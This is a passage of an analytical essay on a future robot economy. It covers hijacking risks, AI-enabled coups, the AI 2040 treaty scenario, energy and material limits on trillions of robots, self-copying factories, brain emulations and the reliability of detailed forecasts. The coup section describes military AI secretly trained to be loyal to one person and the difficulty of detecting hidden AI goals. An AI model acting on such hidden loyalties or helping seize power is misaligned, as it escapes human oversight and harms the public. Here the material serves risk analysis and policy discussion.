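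They think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and they don't estimate how likely such an attack is. Their main advice is to give each robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. Other suggestions include:

- installing updates only when a robot is parked and plugged in at an authorised station
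- giving authorised people a secure way to take over or shut down a robot
- keeping AGI out of robots' control software
- banning capable robots from the most sensitive sites

These measures would conflict with companies' plans for general-purpose humanoids that learn from one another through frequent software updates. Vermeer and colleagues accept that restrictions would have an economic cost and that few, if any, broad restrictions would be no-regrets policies. They want governments to set up regulators now, because standards are cheaper to change before millions of robots are in use. The danger is greatest for countries that import their robots. Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026.

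### Soldiers who can't refuse

A legitimate commander could also misuse a robot force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a small group or even one person seize power, including in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely to try.

*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Military force takes personnel and governments need civil servants, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite Soviet unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Robots that obeyed whoever held the command codes would have attacked.

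AI could add two further dangers. Someone might secretly train military systems to be loyal to a particular person, and a few insiders might have sole access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion or weapons design.

A coup wouldn't need billions of robots. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, and at the production rates Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030, the world's factories could build that many humanoids in two or three months. But today's humanoids couldn't do a soldier's job, and a robot army would still need human mechanics and suppliers, who could refuse to help.

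Designers could also build robot soldiers to refuse unconstitutional orders, which might make them a better safeguard than frightened conscripts. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, checks for secret loyalties, and several independent suppliers for critical systems, so that no one company's AI controls them all. Checking for secret loyalties is the hardest of these because an AI's goals are hidden. Using several suppliers is a more familiar precaution and doesn't require detecting those goals.

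### Law, taxes and rival states

People who expect humans to stay in charge often point to law and ownership, and there is good evidence that legal claims can support people who don't work. Shareholders receive dividends from companies they have never visited, and pensioners live on the output of younger people, because courts and governments uphold their claims. But those claims have always been enforced by human police and officials, and pensioners can count on the sympathy of workers who expect to retire themselves. Ownership would also protect only people who owned something. One reader of Laine's scenario suggested asking for permanent guarantees now, while governments still need their citizens.

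Voters could also tax the machines. Robots may be easier to tax than software, because a company can move its software abroad overnight but can't move a mine. If the economy grew tenfold, a 10 percent tax would raise as much as everyone combined earns today. Several Gulf monarchies fund generous public services with oil revenue, which is evidence that this can work financially, but they give their citizens little say in government. Kulveit and colleagues fear that redistributing AI wealth would also leave citizens with little say, because people who depended on the state for their income would have less power over it.

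The hope that rival states will protect ordinary people by balancing one another has the weakest support. Nuclear powers have avoided full-scale war with each other, so rivalry can protect countries. In the past it also helped citizens, because governments needed mass armies and gave people rights in return for serving. Once robots can fight, rivalry gives governments a reason to spend more on machines and less on people. A government could safely keep relying on human soldiers only if it knew its rivals were doing the same, which would probably require a treaty with inspections.

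## A robot economy slowed by treaty: AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China sign a treaty to slow AI research and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project announced the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and work against America when it suits them.

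The plan slows AI research much more than it slows robots. Factories run by AI still nearly double the American economy every year for most of the 2030s, and the treaty's limit on robots is high enough to allow billions of them.

### From the deal to the handover

The story runs roughly as follows:

- **2028:** AI dominates the presidential election. Congress passes a large AI bill, part of which pays for chip tracking and inspection technology.
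- **2029–2030:** The new president proposes a deal and China accepts. Both countries declare their computing power and stop training new models until inspectors can monitor the work.
- **Early 2030s:** Training resumes under a ceiling on AI's abilities, which the two countries raise together.
- **Around 2035:** They pause when AI matches top human experts at almost every task. Billions of copies then work on preventing misalignment in smarter AIs.
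- **2040:** Governments hand final control over matters such as nuclear weapons to AIs they are confident are aligned. Superintelligence follows.

The inspections depend on AI chips coming from only a few designers and factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the team's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to registered data centres. A secret project that used the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous lead.

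In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles. One is to buy time by keeping AI research at an ordinary pace. Another is total research transparency, which means companies publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. A third is to spread AI widely, so that no company or government gets far ahead of the rest. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two, since competitors can catch up with a leader that isn't racing and publishes its methods.

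The remaining principle, reversibility, deals with a danger that the others create. The world keeps building chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race could begin with 10 to 100 times as much computing power as the old one and would be over much sooner. The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the details: China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese computers, but China would destroy the computers first. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia.

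### Eighty million robots in 2032

Once AI can run factories, a small difference in growth rates becomes a military threat. Astral Codex Ten points out that if America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, America's economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. In AI 2040, the countries therefore confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones and limit the growth of robots and AI chips to fourfold a year.

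*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review posted on LessWrong in July 2026, quotes the American limit for 2032 as 80 million robots, about one for every four Americans. Running a robot requires a permit, which costs about $200,000 because demand is so high.

Fourfold annual growth would match the growth in humanoid output between 2022 and 2025. Working backwards from 80 million at that rate gives 5 million American robots in 2030. Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged and parts makers expanded aggressively. So the starting point is demanding but possible, especially if the limit also counts robot arms and self-driving vehicles. Most of the machines might have to come from China, whose companies make nearly all of today's humanoids.

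Rodriguez and Cox describe a second limit, under which no country's economy may more than double in a year. The choice between one doubling and two makes an enormous difference by 2040:

| Year | US robots, if the number quadruples each year | US robots, if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 80 million | 80 million |
| 2034 | 1.3 billion | 320 million |
| 2036 | 20 billion | 1.3 billion |
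| 2038 | 330 billion | 5 billion |
| 2040 | 5 trillion | 20 billion |

If the number of robots quadrupled every year while output only doubled, the average robot would produce half as much as it did the year before, and permits would soon be worth very little. Either the limit on robots tightens after 2032 or buyers leave part of it unused, so the slower column is the better guide to the late 2030s. Even in that column, the United States alone has a billion robots by 2036, 14 years before Morgan Stanley expects the world to have a billion humanoids.

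The reviewer expects permits to cost more than $200,000. Davidson and Hadshar's figures support this, since their robot does $240,000 worth of work a year and would earn back the price of a $200,000 permit in ten months. But a high price per robot would encourage makers to build fewer, more powerful machines. One giant excavator might need only one permit and do the work of fifty humanoids, so the robot economy could keep growing even after the number of robots reached the limit.

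### Counting robots

Inspectors would find robots harder to count than chips. An advanced chip is useful for training only alongside thousands of others in a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Robots work alone and move around, and any good machine shop can build them. The zones partly solve this, because inspectors can watch the gates and count machines in the factories. The zones help less with robots in homes, hospitals and fields, where many of the benefits would be.

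Armies would be the hardest case for a treaty limiting robots. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to any treaty that closely regulates AI-run mobile machines in areas such as weapons. The same humanoid could stack crates in a warehouse or carry ammunition, so an accurate count would have to include military bases. Inspectors could instead count a scarce part, such as precision reducers, but some robot makers already produce their own.

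Negotiators would also have to divide the total between countries, which the reviewer considers the hardest part of the deal. The United States would object to limits based on the number of robots each country already has, because China would start ahead. An equal limit per person would reduce China's lead, but at one robot for every four people, China could still have about 350 million in 2032, compared with America's 80 million. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

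The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the first treaty and negotiating over them a year or two later. Data centre inspections would then start sooner. But the reviewer expects large job losses by about 2031, and American politicians might then demand strict limits at home while China felt less pressure to match them.

### Output, jobs and the dividend

In the scenario, economic growth reaches about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, which means the economy doubles every 13 or 14 months. The share of Americans with paid work falls from 62 percent in 2027 to 8 percent by 2036–37.

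In AI 2040, world output rises about 200-fold over the 2030s, which means growing about 70 percent a year, or doubling every 16 months. According to the LessWrong review, American growth passes 80 percent a year in 2033 and stays above that through 2039. If the world kept pace with America and grew 85 percent a year for those seven years, its output would rise 74-fold. To reach 200-fold, output would also have to grow 2.7-fold from 2030 through 2032, or nearly 40 percent a year, when the zones were new and AI training had only recently resumed.

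People who lose their jobs live on a citizens' dividend, an equal payment to everyone, which the government funds by selling permits. The $45,000 dividend that the reviewer reports for 2032 would cost about $15 trillion for 340 million people. Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, enough to cover the dividend if the government sold them all that year. If it sold permits only for newly built robots, it would also need the income from chip permits.

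The later dividend figures are harder to reconcile with the growth path above. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, because the government ties it to the amount of computing power. Paying that to every American would cost about $540 trillion a year, or 18 times what the United States now produces. The economy would be only about 17 times its 2030 size by the end of 2035, so the dividend would take essentially all of it. Astral Codex Ten adjusts its figures for extreme deflation, which may explain some of the difference.

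By 2040 the dividend reaches $10 million a year, according to Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast episode with two of the authors, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. That looks affordable again, because American output would be about $17 million per person if it had also grown 200-fold. Americans would be very rich, but nearly all of them would depend on a payment that the government could reduce, and the government would no longer need their labour.

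### Could anyone undo a robot economy?

AI 2040 defines reversibility mainly for data centres, which are large, immobile targets that missiles can destroy in an afternoon. The plan also includes some provision for bombing robots or having them destroy themselves if the deal breaks down. The reviewer asks how reliable that would be.

One difficulty is that robots could replace themselves quickly. If their number can quadruple in a year, destroying three-quarters of them sets growth back by one year, and destroying 99 percent sets it back by a little over three. To return to where the world was before the deal, governments would also have to destroy the robot factories and most of the machines that could rebuild them.

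People would also depend on the robots to live. When only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, robots are growing the food and running the power stations. A government could lose its new data centres and still feed its people, as long as the robots didn't need those data centres for their instructions. But scrapping the robots would risk famine, so a threat to do so would not be very believable. Rivals might therefore expect each other to keep their robots whatever the treaty required.

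A built-in self-destruct command would also be dangerous, because a command that could disable every robot in the country would be an obvious target for the hijackers Vermeer and colleagues worry about.

A more practical version of reversibility would focus on limiting how much robots could help in a new AI race. Governments might keep robots out of chip factories, or place the plants that make chip-making equipment within a rival's reach. Farm and hospital robots could then stay in use after the deal ended. This would preserve much less of the old balance between countries, because the side with more robots would still have a larger industry and could convert it to making weapons.

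A large robot population also makes cheating more rewarding. In the comments on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that a government that secretly built a smarter AI could connect it to robots and drones already in use. If there were few robots, the government would have to build them first, and its rivals would probably notice. The reader preferred to dismantle the chip industry. A co-author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a small secret project would then be a bigger threat because nobody else would have advanced computers.

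### Would governments agree?

AI 2040 puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo gives about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. These figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends Plan A because he thinks every alternative is worse.

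Many of the objections are about China. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several. One is that China would accept equality in AI but never a treaty that preserved an American lead, while America would insist on keeping its lead. Another critic, commenting on the announcement, complained that the scenario treats China as a single actor. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of the leaders who would have to sign it. Someone replied in the same discussion that without the deal, those leaders would lose the race to the United States and could lose their power or their lives as a result.

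That reply works only if Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence is close and they are losing. China is well ahead in robots, so its leaders may see a limit on robots as giving up an advantage in return for American concessions on chips. This could help the negotiations, since each country would have something the other wanted. But it would also link the two limits, so a dispute over robots could end the inspections of data centres.

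Past treaties give mixed evidence about how long a deal would last. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last of them expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years. AI 2040 takes this as a reason to make quick use of the time a deal provides instead of stopping AI research altogether.

A reader of the announcement raised a different political problem, that the American government might take over the AI companies. It has legal powers to do so under the Defense Production Act, and candidates competing to look tough on an unpopular industry would have good reason to promise a takeover. The reader also doubted that a government that really feared superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

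A closely related criticism is that governments could begin with Plan A and then turn it into something authoritarian. In a reply to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one AI 2040 author accepts that this could happen but says the same is true of the other plans. Plan A at least puts advanced AI in the hands of more companies in more countries and lets the public see how it works.

This is a reasonable answer for software, because other companies could use the published research to build a similar system, but it is much weaker for robots. A government that wanted to seize the robots could easily locate them, because they would be in fenced zones and all their permits would be registered. Other groups could learn from the research how to train a robot's AI, but they would still need the robots themselves.

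Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise, finding the scenario so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which side is right. He proposes that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would lead them to accept a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that people have often ignored alarms they had promised to take seriously.

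### Would the robots arrive on time?

The scenario's growth depends on robots that can build power stations, mines and chip factories. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls for a more detailed explanation of the scenario's robot forecasts but is otherwise very favourable. A commenter on the announcement asked what would happen if such robots arrived much later than AI that could do office work.

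Kokotajlo replied that the two are linked. If AI companies are close to automating all of their own research, he argued, they are probably also close to robots that can reliably build and run factories. A commenter with long experience of industrial sites disagreed, saying that even an apparently simple job such as folding sheet metal is very hard to automate, and that permits and deliveries would delay a new factory however clever its designers were. The commenter expected a major robotics company founded today to mature around 2040, and pointed out that SpaceX, founded in 2002, was only now selling shares to the public.

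The date of a share sale is a poor measure of when a technology works, since SpaceX had been launching rockets for years before its share sale. The sheet-metal example is better evidence because it concerns a task robot factories would have to perform constantly. Kokotajlo's argument also omits testing. An AI researcher might take only a week to invent a much better way to train robots, but somebody would still have to test whether the robots could keep a power station running through a winter.

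Binder's estimates are a further reason for doubt. Even with plants running day and night, his automated economy takes a little over two years to double if people consume part of the output. *AI 2040* has America doubling its output in about half that time while paying everyone a large income. Better production methods could make up the difference, but they would have to be in use by 2033 to fit the scenario.

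The reviewer on LessWrong guesses that growth would be 30 to 60 percent a year, which would multiply output 14- to 110-fold over a decade instead of 200-fold. Mowshowitz also finds the economic forecast too optimistic and thinks the plan would survive slower growth. The inspections probably would, since they don't depend on robots, but the dividend is more vulnerable to slower growth. If AI took most office jobs in the early 2030s and useful robots came ten years later, permit sales would raise far less than $16 trillion just as tens of millions of people needed the money. Voters would then have less reason to keep supporting the treaty.

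## From billions to trillions: limits of energy, material and space

At the fastest growth that *AI 2040* allows, the United States alone would have five trillion robots by 2040. A trillion is only ten doublings beyond a billion, but every robot needs power, metal and space. Today's industry could support a billion robots fairly easily. If each weighed 60 kilograms and used 500 watts on average, they would add 2.5 percent to world energy use and weigh as much as 12 days of steel output. A trillion such robots would use 25 times as much energy as the world does now and weigh as much as more than 30 years of steel output.

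### A trillion human-sized robots

A trillion robots of this kind would need 500 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). That is about 25 times the 20 or so terawatts the world now uses from all sources, not counting the energy for the robots' factories, mines and data centres. Sunlight could supply that much, since Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of it and the robots would need about 0.4 percent.

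Nearly all the energy would end up as heat. Spread over the whole planet, 500 terawatts is about 1 watt per square metre, compared with the roughly 3.5 watts trapped by the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. By the usual estimate, doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts and eventually warms the planet by 3°C, so the robots' heat would add about 0.75°C. Unlike the effect of carbon dioxide, this heating would stop if the robots stopped running.

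The total heat also depends on the power source. Nuclear plants turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so supplying the robots' 500 terawatts would release 1,500 terawatts of heat, or 3 watts per square metre. Solar panels on dark ground would add almost no heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight. Panels on pale desert sand would add more, because the sand reflects more sunlight than they do. If the sand reflects 35 percent and the panels reflect 10 percent, panels that receive 2,500 terawatts of sunlight to generate 500 could add as much as 625 terawatts of heat, more than the robots use.

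The robots would weigh 60 billion tonnes, about as much as three decades of world steel output. If each lasted ten years, replacing them would take 6 billion tonnes of material a year, though much of it could be recycled from old robots. Scarcer metals such as copper would be harder to obtain. At 3 kilograms per robot, they would need about three times the world's known copper reserves, so designers would have to use aluminium wherever they could.

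Land would be less of a problem. If the world's land, including Antarctica and the mountains, were divided equally among a trillion robots, each would have about 150 square metres. In a sunny region, 10 square metres of panels could supply one robot, so the panels for all of them would cover about 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the United States. Gaps between rows and losses in storage would increase the area needed.

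Forethought puts the maximum much higher, at 100 trillion humanoids. They would run on 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth and use 100 watts each, as a human body does. Forethought expects energy to limit the number of robots before materials do, because robots could in principle be made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, as people are. The estimate looks too high. Generating that much power with today's solar panels would take 200 million square kilometres, more than all the land on Earth. If the robots had the same carbon content as people, they would also contain about twice as much carbon as all living things do now. Limestone could supply the carbon, but extracting it would take more mining and energy.

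### A trillion one-gram machines

These totals change enormously with the size of the machine. A one-gram machine that used the same power per gram as the humanoid would need about 8 thousandths of a watt:

| | A trillion 60-kilogram robots | A trillion 1-gram machines |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 500 terawatts | 0.008 terawatts |
| Compared with world energy use | 25 times | 0.04 percent |
| Waste heat per square metre of Earth | 1 watt | 0.00002 watts |
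| Total mass | 60 billion tonnes | 1 million tonnes |
| Equivalent steel output | About 30 years | About 5 hours |

Together, the small machines would weigh no more than 17 million humanoids. They might pollinate crops or carry cameras, but they couldn't replace the workers in a steel mill. A forecast of "trillions of robots" is therefore of little use for estimating energy, materials or work unless it also gives their size.

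Small machines might also multiply faster, as small organisms do. Some bacteria double in hours. Forethought bases its upper limit for robots partly on fruit flies, which can become adults in seven days. A female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of about a day.

Forethought also extrapolates from the way costs fall as production grows. At 100 trillion humanoids, the doubling time would be a few days on its conservative assumptions, a few hours on its median ones and less than a second on its aggressive ones. No factory could double in under a second, so the cost trends must break down before that point.

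Forethought accepts that bacteria and flies may be too simple to build an industrial economy, and that a fly can't run software. It suggests that small machines could at some point switch from copying themselves to building more complex machines. Flies also have the advantage of eating food made by other organisms, while a robot economy would have to start from rock and air.

An acorn comes closer to doing that. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes it as essentially a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, but an oak usually takes 20 years or more to produce its first crop, so a machine that starts small may still take decades to copy itself.

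### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a robot in a sea of spare parts. It would pick up parts, check them against the instructions on a tape, assemble a copy of itself and then copy the tape. The design leaves out the hardest problem, which is making the parts.

In a 1980 summer study, published as NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), a team tried to design a factory that would start from lunar soil instead:

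1. A 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon with robots, machinery and a computer.
2. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a platform of basalt slabs.
3. Other robots unpack the factory, which is 120 metres across and uses 1.7 megawatts from a roof of solar cells. Setting it up takes a year.
4. Mining robots dig up soil, and a chemical plant extracts metals and other elements from it.
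5. Machines turn these into parts, which robots assemble into useful products or another factory.

The team assumed that the factory would make its own weight in products every year, rather than calculating the rate from the machinery. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the team chose a weight of 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much and earlier studies had used similar figures, and that it chose the one-year period for similar reasons.

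NASA gives two growth paths:

| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, if each builds its own copy | Factories, if all work together perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 37 million |

The study claims that after 18 working years the factories could make about 4 billion tons a year, roughly as much as all human industry at the time. That would take 36 calendar years, presumably because the solar-powered factories would stand idle during the Moon's two-week nights. The claim also assumes that all the factories work together perfectly to build each new one. With 12,367 factories, they would have to finish another 100-ton factory every 43 minutes. If each factory built its own copy instead, output after 18 working years would be 13 million tons a year, about 280 times less.

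Even the slower path could eventually lead to a trillion 60-kilogram robots being built in a year. That would take about 600 million factories, which would cover a fifth of the Moon. Reaching that many factories by simple doubling would take about 60 years.

Whether this could work depends on closure, the share of its own needs that a factory can meet. Earlier studies of space manufacturing estimated 90 to 96 percent. Earth would supply the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microchips and ball bearings, which are light but hard to make. For 600 million factories, even 4 percent would come to 2.4 billion tons. Elon Musk thinks SpaceX's Starship rockets could eventually lift 10 million tons a year into orbit, according to Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (2026). At that rate, launching these parts would take 240 years.

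Making everything on the Moon would avoid the shipments but require much more digging. NASA calculated that a factory designed around 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil for every kilogram it produced. With the 84 elements that American industry used, it would need nearly 3,000. A factory that made only 90 percent of what it needed on the Moon would need between 2 and 14 kilograms.

The team still aimed for complete closure in materials, including a chip plant, which Freitas and Merkle put at 7 tons for the chips of 1980. Today, the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips weigh about 150 tonnes each, more than the entire seed. AI has probably made the factory easier to control since then, but the chips that run the AI have become much harder to make. NASA considered self-copying factories credible and said that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy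 could be.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg cite the NASA design as a reason to think that automated industry could grow to almost any size. Their subject is why people see no sign of aliens. To show how easily a civilisation could spread, they describe how machines might turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun:

1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
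2. A tenth of the power launches material into space, at a cost of about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing it or is lost.
3. Half of the material becomes solar collectors. Making these and moving them into orbit takes five years.
4. The collectors send power back to Mercury, where it launches more material.

Sunlight near Mercury delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors there could launch enough material in five years to make nearly 700 square kilometres more. About six rounds of this growth would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. They calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass disappearing in the last four years.

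Growth in this calculation is so fast because it includes the energy needed but not the machinery. The mines, launchers and collector factories would also have to grow nearly 700-fold every five years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can automate any task they can perform, including building new factories. Such automation would remove the need for workers, but the assumption doesn't establish that the machines could reproduce quickly enough.

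If such a swarm were possible, a trillion robots would weigh only about as much as a rocky asteroid three or four kilometres across and use a few trillionths of the swarm's power. The AI in *AI 2027* hopes to reach resources on this scale.

The six hours in the paper's title are how long the swarm would need to collect enough energy to launch probes to every galaxy the probes could reach, assuming each carries a 30-gram self-copying machine. With a 500-ton machine, which is closer to designs that engineers have worked out in detail, collecting the energy would take 11,400 years.

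### Plans for the Moon in 2026

SpaceX has announced plans that resemble parts of these proposals. In August 2026, Musk told investors that the company would build satellite factories on the Moon, with robots doing much of the work. An electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver would then throw the satellites into space. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, notes that Musk gave no details about the robots.

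In February, Musk said that lunar factories could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year, as David reports in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*. The lower figure would power a trillion humanoids. SpaceX's first AI satellites would supply 120 kilowatts each, according to *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space* (2026). Reaching 500 terawatts a year would take more than 4 billion of them, while SpaceX operates about 10,000 Starlink communications satellites.

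Current work is much more modest. SpaceX has asked American regulators to approve up to a million AI satellites, which would supply 0.12 terawatts. Musk expects the first to launch in the last quarter of 2027, according to Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν* (2026). The satellites will come from a factory in Texas. Starship was still making test flights in August, and NASA didn't plan to complete its permanent lunar base until 2032.

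Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science whom Kovac interviewed, thinks a lunar satellite factory would probably make economic sense, because launches from the Moon need less fuel. But fuel is a small part of today's launch costs, and somebody would first have to pay for the factory. SpaceX's space business lost $542 million in the quarter Musk was presenting.

Even the satellites may struggle to compete with data centres on the ground. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026) cites a Google estimate that about 10,000 satellites would have to fly in close formation to match one large data centre. Jeff Bezos, who owns a rival rocket company, thinks orbital data centres may take up to 20 years to become cheaper than those on Earth. If orbital data centres succeed sooner, they will show that computing in orbit can be profitable, but they won't test whether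 a factory can copy itself.

### A trillion minds with fewer bodies

Data centres, in orbit or on the ground, could also lead to a population of trillions without trillions of robots. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy of "ems", or brain emulations. An em is a computer model that reproduces the connections in a particular person's brain and so behaves like that person. The population grows in four steps:

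1. Engineers scan the brains of up to about a thousand very productive people.
2. A company trains one em for a job and then copies it as many times as it likes.
3. Competition pushes wages down close to the cost of running an em, and people can no longer earn a living by working.
4. Factories can now produce workers as quickly as machines, so a shortage of labour no longer holds back growth. The economy doubles every few weeks.

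Hanson gets to a trillion by extending a historical pattern. In his essay *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he estimates that foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50 and farmers in communities of 500 to 2,000, while most people today live in urban areas of 100,000 to 10 million. Each size is roughly the square of the one before, and a million squared is a trillion. That would be the size of one community of brain emulations, so their total population could be larger.

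His growth rate comes partly from a similar pattern. The forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 and the industrial economy every 15. Growth therefore became 250 times faster with farming and then 67 times faster with industry. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between 3 and 12 weeks.

Two past jumps are very little evidence for a third. In a 2016 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it requires. Hanson also points to how quickly factories can produce their own weight in goods, but Binder's estimates, which include their suppliers, are several times slower.

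Hanson expected ems (emulated human brains) to arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. That now looks wrong, since AI already does a lot of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But companies can copy ordinary AI as easily as they could copy ems, so the argument that labour can grow as fast as hardware still applies.

Most of the trillion ems would have no physical body. Hanson told Gizmodo that some would clean or assemble things using robot bodies suited to the task, but that most would do desk jobs in virtual offices. If one in a hundred needed a body at any moment, a trillion ems could share 10 billion robots, which would use 5 terawatts. The computers running the ems would use another 20 terawatts if each em needed about 20 watts, as a human brain does. Hanson expects efficient hardware to need much less.

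The bodies could also be tiny. Hanson expects a typical em to think a thousand times as fast as a person, and a body that could keep up would be about a millimetre tall. A three-day trip to the Moon would feel like eight years to such an em. He therefore expects ems to avoid space travel and crowd into a few hot, dense cities on Earth, where cooling pipes would take up about half the space.

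## What a detailed scenario adds to the judgement of risk

Hanson says how tall an em's body would be and how much of its city would be cooling pipes. Such details might help people judge whether a trillion ems are possible, or they might only make the idea easier to picture. The same doubt applies to every robot scenario that gives dates, including Waytek's towel-folding machines and the robot zones of *AI 2027*.

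### What writers learn by filling in the details

AI Futures Project tried to make *AI 2027* as accurate as possible, and compares the exercise to the American military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. Such games can suggest how a president might react to a Chinese offer, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast a factory can grow, because players can't test that in a game.

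An earlier scenario, Kokotajlo (2021), *What 2026 looks like*, used the same method, working forwards so that each year follows from the one before. This makes it harder to skip a step. Kokotajlo argues that most stories are instead written backwards, by choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it.

Writing a detailed scenario can also change the writer's mind. Another forecaster, romeo (2025), spent three Sundays on *A 2032 Takeoff Story* and revised several opinions. The story has China mass-producing fairly advanced chips on its own machines by late 2027. After talking to experts, romeo decided that this date was optimistic for China rather than a middle estimate. The story also has robots learning mainly inside AI-generated video, but romeo now thinks it more plausible that companies will pay people to wear cameras while they work.

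Outsiders can also check a scenario that states numbers and find problems that a vaguer one would hide. *Android Dreams* gives Waytek more revenue than its robots could earn running nonstop, and the citizens' dividend in *AI 2040* would at one point require the entire output of the American economy.

The best-known success of the method comes from the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario team, described the work in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). In 1972 most of Shell's managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. Wack's team wrote out what that would take:

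- Oil companies would have to keep finding enormous new fields.
- Producing countries would have to pump as much as customers wanted, even against their own interests.
- No war, accident or hard winter could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity.

The team called this the "three miracles" scenario. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut supplies, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Wack's team had shown managers that the future they took for granted depended on a lot of luck, though it had not predicted the war. Wack was describing his own work twelve years later, so his account warrants some caution. Even he estimated that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres were acting on the scenarios when the oil shock came.

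Sceptics who expect robots to stay rare until 2050 could try the same exercise. Their forecast requires humanoid output to stop doubling every few months and robot hands to stay clumsy despite heavy investment. Both could easily happen, but sceptics should be able to explain why they would.

### More detail, less probability

Each detail added to a scenario is one more thing that could turn out differently, so a more detailed scenario is less likely to come true. People often judge it to be more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report an experiment on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the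 two countries would then suspend relations.

The geometric mean estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, which could happen for any reason, including an invasion of Poland. The invasion gave the analysts a cause for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

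Tversky and Kahneman's most famous test describes an imaginary woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. Critics object that students may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. This objection doesn't apply to the Istanbul experiment, where each analyst saw only one version. Readers of a single scenario are in the same position as the analysts who read about Poland.

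Counting cases makes this kind of error less common. In another of their experiments, 65 percent of students made it when they estimated percentages of men with heart attacks, but only 25 percent did when they estimated how many men out of 100. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures the two countries' AIs would agree on a joint successor.

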